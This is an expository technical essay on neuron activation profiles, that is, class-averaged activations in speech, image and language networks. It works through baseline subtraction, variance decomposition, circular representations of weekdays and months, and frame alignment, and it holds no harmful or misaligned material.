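# When averaging neural-network activations over a class is informative

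## How a class-average activation profile is computed

A class-average activation profile summarizes how a neural network responds to a group of related inputs, such as pictures of the handwritten digit 7 or recordings of a spoken "t". A researcher runs every member of the group through the network, records the numbers the network computes on the way to its output, and averages them over the group. Researchers mainly use these averages to compare groups. Krug (2024), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, points out that a listener expects a spoken "a" and a spoken "e" to resemble each other more than either resembles a "t". If a speech network's averages show the same pattern, that is a sign that the network has learned something real about the sounds, and researchers can see this without interpreting individual neurons.

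### Neurons, layers and feature maps

An artificial neural network consists of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, using weights set during training, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation for a given input to the network. One common function, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged, so its activations are never negative. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier ones. The activations of all the neurons in a layer, listed in a fixed order, form an activation vector, so a layer of 128 neurons produces a vector of 128 numbers.

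Networks for speech and images are often convolutional. A convolutional layer applies a small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of the input, and the activations that one filter produces make up a feature map. The feature map is a grid for images and can be a single row along the time axis for sound. Krug and Stober (2025), in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, count each position in a feature map as a separate neuron, which makes activation vectors very long. They mention that a simple classifier for 126 groups would need 101,154,816 parameters on one early layer of the image network ResNet50, which works out to 802,816 activations per image.

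A class, or group, is any set of inputs that a researcher chooses to average together. It doesn't have to correspond to a label that the network predicts. Krug and Stober grouped photographs of faces by race, age and gender and fed them to networks that predict none of these labels.

### Why one input is not enough

Two recordings of the same sound produce different activations. The usual unit in speech research is the phoneme, a basic sound of a language, which sounds different across speakers and words. *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* (2021) uses TIMIT, a collection of 6,300 English recordings by 630 speakers, cut into about 330,000 overlapping frames. A high activation in one frame might come from the phoneme, a deep voice, or a neighboring vowel, and a single activation vector isn't enough to tell which. Averaging activations over many frames of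 the same phoneme should largely cancel the effects of voice and articulation and leave what the frames have in common.

The Magdeburg group took this idea from brain research. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and the response to a single sound or picture is hard to see among the brain's other activity. Marochko and Longo, in *An application of Integrated Gradients for the analysis of the P3b*, call some of this activity time-locked, meaning that it occurs at a fixed delay after a stimulus. So researchers present the stimulus many times, line up the recordings at the moment of the stimulus, and average them. Activity unrelated to the stimulus tends towards its expected value, while the response remains because it recurs every time. If the unrelated activity is independent from one recording to the next, averaging a hundred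 recordings cuts its spread to a tenth. Researchers call the averaged curve the event-related potential.

Krug and Stober (2018), in *Introspection for convolutional automatic speech recognition*, applied the procedure to a network that predicts letters from speech. Its input is a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment, and each predicted letter depends on a frame of 206 time steps by 128 frequency bands. They collected the frames for which the network predicted the same letter, shifted them so that the letter fell at the same position in each, and averaged them. At this stage they averaged only the inputs. Later that year Krug, in *Neuron Activation Profiles for Interpreting Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, applied the averaging to the hidden layers, those between input and output, and gave the profiles their current name. Instead of shifting the frames,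 this version sorted the averaged values of each feature map along the time axis, so a profile recorded how strongly a filter responded but not when.

An EEG recording contains noise, so the same stimulus never gives the same trace twice, and most of what averaging removes is a nuisance. A trained network, however, gives the same activations every time it receives the same input. *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* cites this determinism as the reason it uses averaging to remove variation in the input data. Everything the average removes in a network is therefore a real difference between members of the class, which the network computed. Whether that difference is a nuisance depends on what the researcher wants to know. For example, averaging out speakers' accents is useful in a study of phonemes but would remove what a study of accents is trying to measure.

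### The formula

A class average usually contains a large component that is not specific to the class. When Krug and Stober averaged their frames in 2018, they could see no interpretable difference between the averages for different letters, and the average over all letters looked much the same. Part of the reason is that speech has more energy at low frequencies than at high ones, whatever the letter. In his lecture slides, *Introspection* (2019), Krug describes letter-specific information as overshadowed "by being a letter at all".

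The remedy is to subtract the average over all the classes being compared. After Krug and Stober did this, the frames for the letter "a" showed two bands of raised intensity, near 700 and 2,700 hertz. Vowels are combinations of such bands. The frames for "t" showed a brief burst across all frequencies, as the release of a *t* does.

Krug and Stober's 2025 paper writes the calculation out for any layer. With a(x) for the activation vector that input x produces, |G| for the number of inputs in group G, and N for the number of inputs in all groups together, it comes to this:

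μ(G) = (1/|G|) · Σ a(x), summing over the members x of G

μ = (1/N) · Σ a(x), summing over all N inputs

NAP(G) = μ(G) − μ

The first line is the class average, the second is the overall average, and the third is the neuron activation profile (NAP). As an example with invented numbers, suppose a layer has three neurons and the researcher has four recordings of "a" and two of "t".

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
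|---|---|---|---|
| "a", recording 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| "a", recording 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| "a", recording 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| "a", recording 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| "t", recording 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| "t", recording 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Class average of "a" | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Class average of "t" | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Overall average | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| NAP of "a" | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| NAP of "t" | −2 | +2 | 0 |

For neuron 1, the four "a" recordings add up to 20 and average 5. All six recordings add up to 24 and average 4. The profile of "a" therefore has the value 5 − 4 = 1 at that neuron.

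The sign of a profile value shows only whether a class lies above or below the baseline. Neuron 2 has a value of −1 for "a" although none of its activations is negative. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps* (2019) attributes the mixed signs to the subtraction. Neuron 3 is as active as any neuron in the table, but its profile value is zero because it is equally active for both classes.

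That baseline depends on which other classes are included. Adding recordings of "s" to the table would change the profiles of "a" and "t", even though their activations would stay the same. Class sizes matter too, because the formula counts every input once, which gives larger classes more influence on the overall average. This is why "t", with two recordings, is twice as far from the baseline as "a", with four. A plain average of the two class averages would give a baseline of (3.5, 2.5, 5), and the profiles would become (1.5, −1.5, 0) for "a" and (−1.5, 1.5, 0) for "t". Class sizes in real data can be much more uneven. In the face photographs, the groups ranged from 22 pictures to 2,972, and Krug and Stober capped them at 640, which still leaves a ratio of about 29 to 1.

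How much the choice of baseline matters depends on what a researcher does with the profiles. Subtracting the same vector from two class averages does not change the straight-line distance between them. In the example, the class averages differ by (3, −3, 0), and so do the profiles. Subtraction can, however, change the angle between them. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and −1 for two that point in opposite directions, is 0.81 for the class averages and −1 for the profiles. With only two classes, the profiles' cosine similarity is always −1 because the overall average lies on the line between the class averages, so it gives no information about "a" and "t".

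### Choices along the way

In the output layer, the profile depends on whether the average is taken over the network's raw scores, called logits, or over probabilities. Classifiers usually convert logits into probabilities with the softmax function, and a confident network then outputs a value close to 1 for one class and close to 0 for the rest. Averaging these probabilities by class puts every class at nearly the same distance from every other. The 2018 letter profiles had this defect, and in the 2021 paper the Magdeburg group averaged the logits instead.

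They also weighted the profiles by saliency, an idea that Krug and Stober (2020) had introduced a year earlier in *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*. For each input, they compute how much a small change in each activation would change the score of the predicted output. They then average these sensitivities over the class and rescale them to between 0 and 1. Multiplying the profile by the result shrinks the values of neurons that have little influence on the prediction, but the profile then mixes how active a neuron is with how much it influences the prediction. In the 2020 paper, the difference between letters and phonemes was smaller than with unweighted profiles, and Krug and Stober thought the weighting was the most likely cause.

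For image networks, Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022) return to the plain version in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*. They stack the class profiles into a table with one row per class and one column per neuron, so ten handwritten digits and a layer of 128 neurons give a 10-by-128 table. They then arrange the neurons on a flat map so that neurons with similar columns lie close together, and colour the map for each class, red for positive values and blue for negative ones, much as EEG researchers draw activity on an outline of the head. In a convolutional network, they colour each feature map by its average value, which discards where in the picture the response occurred. Krug and Stober (2025) used such maps alongside classifiers trained on the activations, and found that the image networks separated faces by age more clearly than by ethnicity or gender.

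*Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) describes CNNVis, a tool that uses class averages to group neurons with similar roles. For each neuron, CNNVis computes the average activation on every class and lists these averages as a vector. In the table above, neuron 1 would have the vector (5, 2) and neuron 3 the vector (5, 5). The tool then clusters the neurons by these vectors, because a training set can hold millions of images and comparing neurons image by image takes too long. The test network had 50,000 training images in ten classes, so the averages replace 50,000 numbers per neuron with ten. Researchers also subtract one class average from another and treat the difference as the direction of a concept. In language models, this difference can serve as a steering vector, which is added to the activations to change the model's behaviour.

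### Spread within a class and between classes

All these uses rely on an average, which can be close to the members of its class or far from them. Within-class variance is the average squared distance between each member and its own class average, taken over all members. Between-class variance is the average squared distance between each class average and the overall average, with each class weighted by its size. In the invented example, the within-class variance is 2 and the between-class variance is 4. The classes are further apart than their members are scattered, so the averages are a fair description of both classes. The profiles in the last two rows of the table would be identical if the six recordings were scattered ten times as widely around the same two averages.

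The Magdeburg group found that the profile of a letter with several pronunciations resembled that of the most common pronunciation. They conclude in *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* that the profiles are best suited to groups with small within-class variance (which they call intra-group variance), so they averaged over single phonemes rather than broader groups such as vowels. They do not specify how small the variance must be. A single threshold may not be enough, because two classes can have the same variance even if the members of one scatter evenly around their average and the members of the other form separate clumps with none near the average.

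## What the mean keeps and what it loses

The class average is the point with the smallest average squared distance to the members of the class, and this is the exact sense in which it represents them. That sense is modest because every collection of vectors has such a point, however little its members have in common. A short calculation proves that the average minimizes this distance and also gives the amount of activity that the average leaves out.

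### The closest single point

Let μ be the average of a class and p any other vector that someone might propose to represent it. The difference between a member x and p can go by way of the average: x − p = (x − μ) + (μ − p). Squaring the length of both sides and averaging over the members produces a squared term for each bracket and a cross term, which is twice the dot product of μ − p with the average of x − μ. Deviations from an average always average to zero, so the cross term drops out. With bars for the length of a vector, this leaves

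average of |x − p|² = average of |x − μ|² + |μ − p|²

The first term on the right does not depend on p. The second is zero when p is the class average and positive everywhere else, so the class average minimizes the sum.

The mean is the point with the smallest average squared distance to the members of the class. Squaring gives large distances much more weight, so one extreme member can pull the mean away from all the others. For example, if a neuron's activation is 0 in nine recordings and 100 in a tenth, the mean is 10, which matches none of the recordings. The point with the smallest average ordinary distance to them is 0.

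The formula also splits up the variance. If p is the average over all inputs, then averaging both sides over the classes, with each class weighted by its size, gives

total variance = within-class variance + between-class variance

Total variance here means the average squared distance of all inputs from the overall average. For the six invented recordings of "a" and "t" in the previous section, it is 6, made up of 2 within classes and 4 between them. Replacing each recording with its class average would therefore keep two-thirds of the variance and lose one-third. Each neuron's variance can be split the same way. Three-quarters of neuron 1's variance lies between the classes. Neuron 3 varies as much as neuron 1 among recordings of the same sound, but none of its variance lies between classes.

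Finally, p can be the zero vector. The left side is then the members' average squared length, and rearranging gives an identity for the length of the mean:

|μ|² = average of |x|² − average of |x − μ|²

If all the activation vectors in a class are identical, their mean is as long as each of them. The more the vectors differ, the shorter the mean is relative to them, and it can be zero even when every vector is large.

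### A class with three features

Suppose a layer represents three features, each with its own neuron. Feature A is 10 in every member of a class. Feature B is 10 in half the members and 0 in the rest. Feature C is +10 in half the members and −10 in the rest, and its sign is independent of B. The class then has four kinds of member in equal numbers.

| | A | B | C | Squared length | Squared distance from the mean |
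|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 10 | 10 | +10 | 300 | 125 |
| Member 2 | 10 | 10 | −10 | 300 | 125 |
| Member 3 | 10 | 0 | +10 | 200 | 125 |
| Member 4 | 10 | 0 | −10 | 200 | 125 |
| Average | 10 | 5 | 0 | 250 | 125 |

The mean is (10, 5, 0), and its squared length is 100 + 25 + 0 = 125, which agrees with the identity, 250 − 125 = 125. This is half the squared length of a typical member. Every member lies about 11.2 from the mean, which is also the mean's distance from the zero vector.

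The mean preserves only A. B averages 5, a value that no member has, and the average would be the same if every member had B at exactly 5. C averages 0, the same as a feature that the network never activates for this class, even though C varies more than the other two.

The variance of each feature restores some of the information that the mean loses. It is 0 for A, 25 for B and 100 for C, which add up to the 125 in the last column. A researcher who saw the variances next to the mean would notice C at once, but would not learn whether B and C vary together. If the members with B at 10 were exactly the ones with C at +10, the class would consist of two kinds of member instead of four, but every average and variance in the table would stay the same. Only the covariance of B and C, the average product of their deviations from their means, would change, rising from 0 to 50.

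C can vanish completely only where activations can be both positive and negative. After a rectified linear unit, which never outputs a negative number, a layer would need two neurons to represent C, one for each sign. They would output (10, 0) for half the members and (0, 10) for the other half, so the average would be (5, 5). C would then look like B, blurred but visible. In language models, researchers usually average the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. Its entries can be negative, so C can cancel completely there. Cancellation can also shorten a steering vector built from averages or reduce it to zero.

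For any fixed set of weights, the weighted sum of the mean's entries equals the average of the members' weighted sums. The next layer begins by computing such sums, so up to that point the mean can stand in for the class. The non-linear function that follows does not generally preserve this equality. For example, a neuron that takes C as input with a weight of 1 and sets negative values to zero outputs 10, 0, 10 and 0 for the four members, an average of 5, but it outputs 0 for the mean. Running a class average through the remaining layers therefore does not generally give the network's average output for the class.

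### More members do not make a class more uniform

None of these losses comes from a shortage of data, because the table describes the whole class. In practice a researcher has only a sample of the members, and the sample's average differs from the class average. This sampling error shrinks as the sample grows. It is usually measured by the standard error, which *Biostatistics as a Tool for Medical Research* defines as the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. The standard deviation of C is 10 regardless of sample size, so the standard error of its average is 1 with a sample of a hundred members and 0.1 with ten thousand.

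The same holds for the vector as a whole. The expected squared error of the sample average is the within-class variance divided by the number of members, or 125/n here. With ten thousand members, the sample average is typically about 0.11 from the true average, but a member is still typically about 11.2 from either average.

Researchers in other fields often confuse the standard error with the standard deviation. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* lists this confusion among the most frequent data-entry errors in such reviews, and *Biostatistics as a Tool for Medical Research* criticizes a study of lupus patients that reported their mean age as 42.6 years with a standard error of 2 years. That standard error doesn't show that most of the patients were in their early forties, though a hurried reader might think so. With a hundred patients, a standard error of 2 years would mean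 a standard deviation of 20 years. A confidence interval has the same limitation because it is an extension of the standard error, as *Guidelines for selecting variability measure in limited-size ANOVA experiments* explains. A narrow interval around a class average shows that the researcher has estimated the average precisely, but the class may still have no members near it.

A feature that cancels out in the class mean can still appear in the mean of a small sample. In a random sample of four members, the positive and negative values of C balance only three times in eight. Otherwise the sample average of C is ±5 or ±10, and C looks like a feature of the class. As the sample grows, the average of C tends towards zero, so a more accurate estimate of the mean shows less of C.

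The square-root rule assumes the members are independent draws. Frames that overlap in time, like the ones the Magdeburg group cut from the TIMIT recordings, share much of their sound, and so do frames from the same speaker. An average over a thousand such frames is therefore less precise than the rule predicts.

### Features that only some members have

Most features in a language model are probably more like B than like A. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) starts from the hypothesis that a hidden state, the activation vector at one layer for one word, is a sum of many features. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction or small set of directions, and most of the time it is inactive and adds nothing to the sum.

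If an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength, then the class average is the sum of pᵢ · mᵢ · vᵢ over all features. Here pᵢ is the share of members in which feature i is active, mᵢ is its average strength in those members, and vᵢ is its direction. The average therefore includes every feature that is active in any member, scaled down by how often it occurs.

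Suppose A stays at 10 in every member and a hundred new features replace B and C. Each new feature is active at 10 in a random 5 percent of the members, so a typical member has A and about five of the others. The mean has A at 10 and each of the others at 0.5, a pattern that no member comes close to. The members' average squared length is 600, the within-class variance is 475, and the mean's squared length is again 125.

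This distortion favors what the members share. A makes up a sixth of the members' average squared length but four-fifths of the mean's. Averaging is useful for finding shared features because it shrinks everything else, and a researcher who wants to know what distinguishes the class as a whole loses little. Small entries in the mean are ambiguous, however. A value of 0.5 could come from a feature that is strong in one member out of twenty or weak in all of them, just as B's 5 could come from half the members or all of them.

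It could also come from neither. Engels and colleagues describe the hypothesis that a layer represents many more features than it has dimensions. If so, the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, and each overlaps slightly with others. These overlaps hardly matter in a single member of the class, where few features are active, but they can add up in the mean, which combines the features of all members. If the other 99 rare features each had a cosine similarity of 0.01 with a given direction, they would together add about 0.5 to the mean's value along it, as much as a real feature would at its true frequency. A weak component along a feature's direction is therefore poor evidence that the feature occurs in the class at all.

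### When a large spread does no harm

The average of a class can be very useful even when the within-class variance is large, depending on which directions the variance lies in. In the three-feature example, it lies in two of the three directions, whereas a modern network has thousands of directions.

Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions, the width of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, and the members of a class vary around their average independently in each dimension, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The within-class variance is 4,096 × 0.01 = 40.96, so a typical member lies about 6.4 from its class average. A second class has the same size and spread, and its average differs from the first by 2 along a single direction. A typical member is then more than three times as far from its own average as the two averages are from each other, and the between-class variance is only 1. By the comparison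 in the previous section, these averages should be uninformative.

Yet along the line that joins the two averages, members deviate from their own average by only about 0.1, and the averages are 20 standard deviations apart, so a boundary halfway between them would almost never misclassify a member. Deviations in the other 4,095 directions don't change which average is closer, because they add the same amount to a member's squared distance from each. A member is typically 6.40 from its own class's average and 6.71 from the other's, a small but very reliable difference.

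If the same variance of 40.96 were spread evenly over only 16 directions, one of them the line between the averages, the standard deviation along that line would be 1.6. The averages would be only 1.25 standard deviations apart, and with bell-shaped spreads more than a quarter of the members would fall on the wrong side of the midpoint, even though neither the averages nor the total variances had changed. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) applies a general theory of this from research on learning from few examples. Errors become rarer when the class centers are further apart relative to the spread, when the spread extends over more dimensions, and when less of it lies along the line between the centers.

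Accuracy seems to depend on different quantities in brains and in networks. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, estimated the same quantities from brain scans and image-network layers. Differences in accuracy between areas of the visual cortex came from the distance between class centers, while differences across most network layers came from the number of dimensions.

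With small samples, though, having many dimensions makes the distance between averages unreliable. Along any one direction, the average of 22 members is off by only about 0.02 in this example. But the errors in all 4,096 directions add up, and the averages of two samples of 22 from the same class would be about 1.9 apart, almost as far as the true distance of 2 between the two classes. With 640 members in each sample, they would be about 0.36 apart. The face photographs in the previous section came in groups of 22 to 640, so ranking those groups by the straight-line distance between their averages will tend to make the small groups look the most distinctive, whether or not they are.

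The example also assumes a cloud with the same width in every direction. *An empirical study of pretrained representations for few-shot classification* (2019) points out that assigning inputs to the nearest class average amounts to modelling each class as a bell curve with this shape. Real classes have a different shape, and Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) measured how much that matters in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*. They used DINOv3, an image network with 4,096-dimensional vectors, and the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection. They assigned each image to the class whose average, scaled to length 1, had the largest dot product with the image's vector. This got 85.5 percent of images right.

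R is the spread of a class divided by the length of its average, and it ranged from 0.4 to 4.3 across classes. By the length identity, the squared length of the average is 1/(1 + R²) of the members' average squared length, which is 86 percent for the tightest class and about 5 percent for the loosest. Classes with similar R differed widely in accuracy, from 61.8 to 99.6 percent among the 89 classes with R between 1.2 and 1.3. If the spread were random in direction, even R = 4.3 should cause no errors, and accuracy should begin to fall only at an R of around 20.

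Avidan and colleagues then randomly rotated each class's deviations around its average. This changes only the directions in which members deviate, and preserves the averages, the within-class variance and the distances between members of a class. Accuracy rose to 100 percent. The errors had come from members that deviate towards the averages of a few similar or co-occurring classes. Some leopards, for example, deviate towards jaguars and cheetahs, and some king crabs towards plates. The rotation raised accuracy to at least 99.9 percent in 12 networks for images, sound and text.

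The size of the spread and accuracy can even rise together. When Qwen3 language models predicted the next content word in children's stories, the mean R rose from 1.98 in the smallest model to 2.20 in the largest, and accuracy rose from 41 to 57 percent.

This complicates the Magdeburg group's advice to average over classes with small within-class variance. The rotated and unrotated classes have exactly the same variance but very different error rates, so no single variance threshold could be right. Also, a class average that keeps 5 percent of its members' squared length describes each of them poorly, but it may be enough to recognize them.

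### Days, months and other curves

Each feature so far has varied in strength along one direction. Engels and colleagues looked for features that need more than one direction. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, and grouped the dictionary vectors that point in similar directions. In one group from the language model GPT-2, the days of the week lay in calendar order around a circle. In other groups, the months and the years of the twentieth century were also arranged in order around circles.

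The average of points spaced evenly around a circle is the circle's center, where none of the points lies. If the seven days of the week are spaced this way, rotating the circle by one-seventh of a turn moves each day onto the next. The set of points stays the same, so its average does too, and the center is the only point that this rotation leaves in place. The length identity gives the same result. If every day lies at distance 1 from the center, the average squared length and the variance are both 1, so the mean, measured from the center, has length 0.

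The average activation over all seven weekday names is nonzero because the names share whatever marks a word as a day of the week. As in the earlier example, this shared part behaves like A, and the position on the circle behaves like C. The average is useful for comparing days with months, but it can't show how a model distinguishes Monday from Thursday. That requires a separate class for each day. The overall average is then a good baseline, though it represents no particular day, because subtracting it puts the zero point at the center of the circle and each day's profile points outward in its own direction.

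Engels and colleagues also tested whether changing the position on the circle changes the model's answer. They prompted Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with text such as "Two days from Monday is", replaced the circular part of the activation for "Monday" with the point for another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation vector. In Mistral, they also tried points at many distances from the center, out to twice the circle's radius. They conclude that the angle encodes the day, and the angle is undefined at the center.

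Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain where the circle comes from. How often two months appear near each other in text depends almost entirely on the time between them, so January is to March as June is to August. They prove that a simple word-embedding model, which learns only from such co-occurrences, must then give the month at angle θ on the calendar the coordinates

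(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …)

up to a common factor, with a₁, a₂ and so on getting smaller. The first two coordinates draw the circle and the others add ripples. Every coordinate averages to zero over the year, so the loss is the same in all of them. The shape is also hard to destroy. It survived in models of moderate size when Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words vary with the seasons too.

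*Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that the model Mistral Large 2 represents 38 objects in the night sky on a sphere, whose center is as empty as a circle's. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trains small networks on artificial data with a figure-of-eight structure. The average of a figure of eight is the point where its two loops cross. This point lies on the curve, right next to some members, but those members come from opposite phases of the cycle.

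The mean loses less when a class covers only part of a curve. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, the average of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday lies in the direction of Tuesday, three-quarters of the radius from the center. The average of Tuesday and Friday lies in a direction between Wednesday and Thursday, at 22 percent of the radius.

This matters for steering because the straight path from one class average to another runs through such in-between averages. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved the activations of Llama-3.1-8B in small steps from the average for one day of the week to the average for another. When they followed a curve fitted through the seven averages, the model's answer passed through the days in order. When they followed the straight path, the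 model's probability jumped between days that are not neighbors, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single day.

Wurgaft and colleagues found a similar problem with distances between averages. For weekdays, the difference in the model's output had a correlation of 0.99 with distance along the curve and 0.89 with straight-line distance. For months, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a theoretical reason. It shows that if similarity between activations reflects similarity in meaning only for close neighbors, larger distances in meaning correspond to path lengths along the curve. Comparing class averages by straight-line distance, as in the previous section, is therefore safest when the classes are not far apart on a curve.

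Two other studies from 2026 limit what a ring of averages can show. In one of them, *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) confirm that Llama-3.1-8B arranges months in a circle at the word that names the month. To find the month six months after August, however, the model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, gets 14, and converts that to February in later layers, rather than rotating around the circle. Copying the intermediate result into a plain addition problem made the model answer 14. Engels and colleagues found that changing the position on the circle changes the answer, which fits with this result because the model still has to read the starting month from the circle. But their stronger claim that the circle is the basic unit of the computation does not fit, at least in this model.

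*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether points on the ring between the average activations for days of the week mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" moved a day's activation slightly towards the day before and "very late" towards the day after, as if points between two days represented times between them. The paper repeated this experiment in Llama-3.1-8B with clock times. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and weather phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of about the same size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move in another direction changed it by one to two hours. The paper concludes that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, and that the smooth curve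 between them is a product of the fitting. Days are discrete, so this may not apply to something like color.

Their data also contain an example of harmless spread. In 32,799 excerpts of web text ending in the name of a day, activations for the same day scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, a large amount given that the averages for neighboring days were 0.90 of the radius apart. Gupta and colleagues then swapped the final day for each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions from each. The scatter fell to 0.23, so about seven-eighths of the variance had come from the preceding text, which shifted the activations for all seven days together. Class averages computed from ordinary text are free of this effect only if each day appears in similar contexts, which may not hold because some texts mention Saturday more than Tuesday.

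They also tried sentences that leave the day open, such as "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Wednesday, her flight leaves." The activations formed two clusters, one in the direction of each day, so Gupta and colleagues analyzed the clusters separately. Both clusters moved closer to the center as the sentences became less certain. If the clusters were equally large, a single average over the sentences undecided between Monday and Wednesday would point at Tuesday, a day that none of them mentions.

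## Averaging when the same feature appears at different positions

Averaging activations over a class can obscure a feature that all its members share if the feature appears at a different position in each. A position is a moment in a speech recording, a place in a photograph, or a token (a word or word piece) in a text. Each position in a feature map counts as a separate neuron, so a burst of activity at 100 milliseconds and the same burst at 160 milliseconds raise two different entries of the activation vector. The average then looks as if the class had two features, each present in only some of its members.

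### How much height a shifted feature loses

Suppose a filter responds to a sound with a bell-shaped bump of activity of height 1 and width s, where the width is the standard deviation of the bell curve. In each recording the bump has a random shift u, and the shifts also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation j. The average over many recordings is then a lower and wider bell curve:

one recording: exp(−(t − u)² / 2s²)

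average: s/√(s² + j²) · exp(−t² / 2(s² + j²))

The peak falls from 1 to s/√(s² + j²), and the width grows from s to √(s² + j²). For a bump with a width of 20 milliseconds, this gives:

| Spread of the shifts (j) | Height of the average | Width of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 1.00 | 20 ms |
| 10 ms | 0.89 | 22 ms |
| 20 ms | 0.71 | 28 ms |
| 60 ms | 0.32 | 63 ms |

The height depends only on the ratio of j to s. Shifts half the bump's width reduce the height by about a tenth, and shifts three times its width reduce it by two-thirds. Averaging more recordings doesn't restore the height, because the formula already describes the average of infinitely many.

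The squared length of the average shrinks by the same factor, s/√(s² + j²). By the length identity in the previous section, when the spread is 60 milliseconds, 68 percent of the members' squared length is therefore within-class variance, even though the members differ only in timing.

Averaging removes fine detail first. If the filter responds with two equal bumps 80 milliseconds apart, the average still has two peaks when j is 20 milliseconds but only one when j is 60. This is because two equal bell curves merge when they are less than two standard deviations apart. Signals that swing above and below zero lose even more, since peaks in one recording cancel troughs in another. In the average, a wave with period P keeps exp(−2π²j²/P²) of its height. For a period of 100 milliseconds, that is 45 percent at j = 20 and less than 0.1 percent at j = 60.

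### Aligning speech frames before averaging

Aligning the recordings before averaging them can correct for differences in position. EEG researchers can align recordings at the stimulus because they know when it occurred, but a researcher who studies a speech network often doesn't know which moment of the recording led to a prediction. The network in *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* makes each prediction for the center of a frame, but it was trained to predict the phonemes in the right order, not at the right time, so the sound behind a prediction can lie well away from the center.

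The Magdeburg group uses the network itself to find the time on which to align each frame. They run the frame through the network and note which output unit has the highest score at the center. Then they compute the gradient of that unit's logit with respect to every activation in a layer, the same sensitivity they use to weight the profiles. Gradients can have isolated spikes, so they smooth them by averaging neighboring values in 2-by-2 blocks. They multiply each smoothed gradient by its activation and find the time when the absolute value of this product is largest. Finally, they shift the layer's activations to put that time at the center, cropping one side and filling the other with zeros.

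The 2018 version had used the gradient alone. In 2020, Krug and Stober multiplied it by the activation, because a prediction can be very sensitive to an inactive neuron, and such a neuron is a poor marker of where a sound occurred. They kept the plain gradient for the input spectrogram. They had rescaled the spectrograms, so a zero no longer meant that a frequency was absent, and multiplying the gradient by the input would have hidden sounds of average loudness.

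To test the alignment, the group needed to know when each sound occurred. The TIMIT recordings come with phonemes marked by time, so the group trained two networks to predict phonemes instead of letters. The shallow network had five convolutional layers below its output layer, and the deep one had the full architecture. The group then checked whether the predicted phoneme matched the one marked at the center of the frame.

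| | Shallow model | Deep model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct phoneme at the center before alignment | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| Correct phoneme at the center after alignment | 59.3% | 38.8% |
| Correct phoneme within two time steps (16 ms) after alignment | 80.3% | 58.6% |
| Average distance from the phoneme after alignment | 26 ms | 37 ms |

The highest possible score was 93.6 percent, because in the remaining frames the network predicted a phoneme that did not occur anywhere in the frame.

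These are large improvements, but they don't directly measure how much sharper the averages became. Smearing depends on how much the positions vary, rather than how far they are from the center. If the network always responded 100 milliseconds late, almost no frame would have the right phoneme at its center, yet the unaligned average would still be sharp. The 3.7 percent therefore doesn't show how blurred the average was before alignment. Some blurring can also remain among frames scored as correct after alignment, because the alignment point can fall anywhere in the phoneme, and in a long vowel it can shift by tens of milliseconds.

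The group argues that aligning most frames correctly is enough because the average includes all of them. This is reasonable if the misaligned frames are scattered, since they add only a low, wide background. If they all landed on the same wrong sound, that sound would appear in the profile as if it belonged to the class. In the deep model, six of the seven worst-aligned phonemes were closures, the short silences before the release of a *p* or *t*. The group suspected that the model was recognizing closures by the sounds that follow them, but they found no pattern they could interpret in the phonemes the alignment had picked out instead.

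They suspect that the deep model did worse because it overfit, memorizing the training recordings so that it could predict a phoneme without relying on the moment when the speaker says it. The low score would then reflect a problem with the model rather than the method. They did not test this, and they analyzed training and test recordings together, so the results don't show whether alignment was any better on the test recordings. The deep model also takes in a longer stretch of sound, and its gradients pass through more layers. Either difference could make the peak harder to locate. The shallow model's result shows that the method can work, but not that it works equally well in deep networks, which most need explanation.

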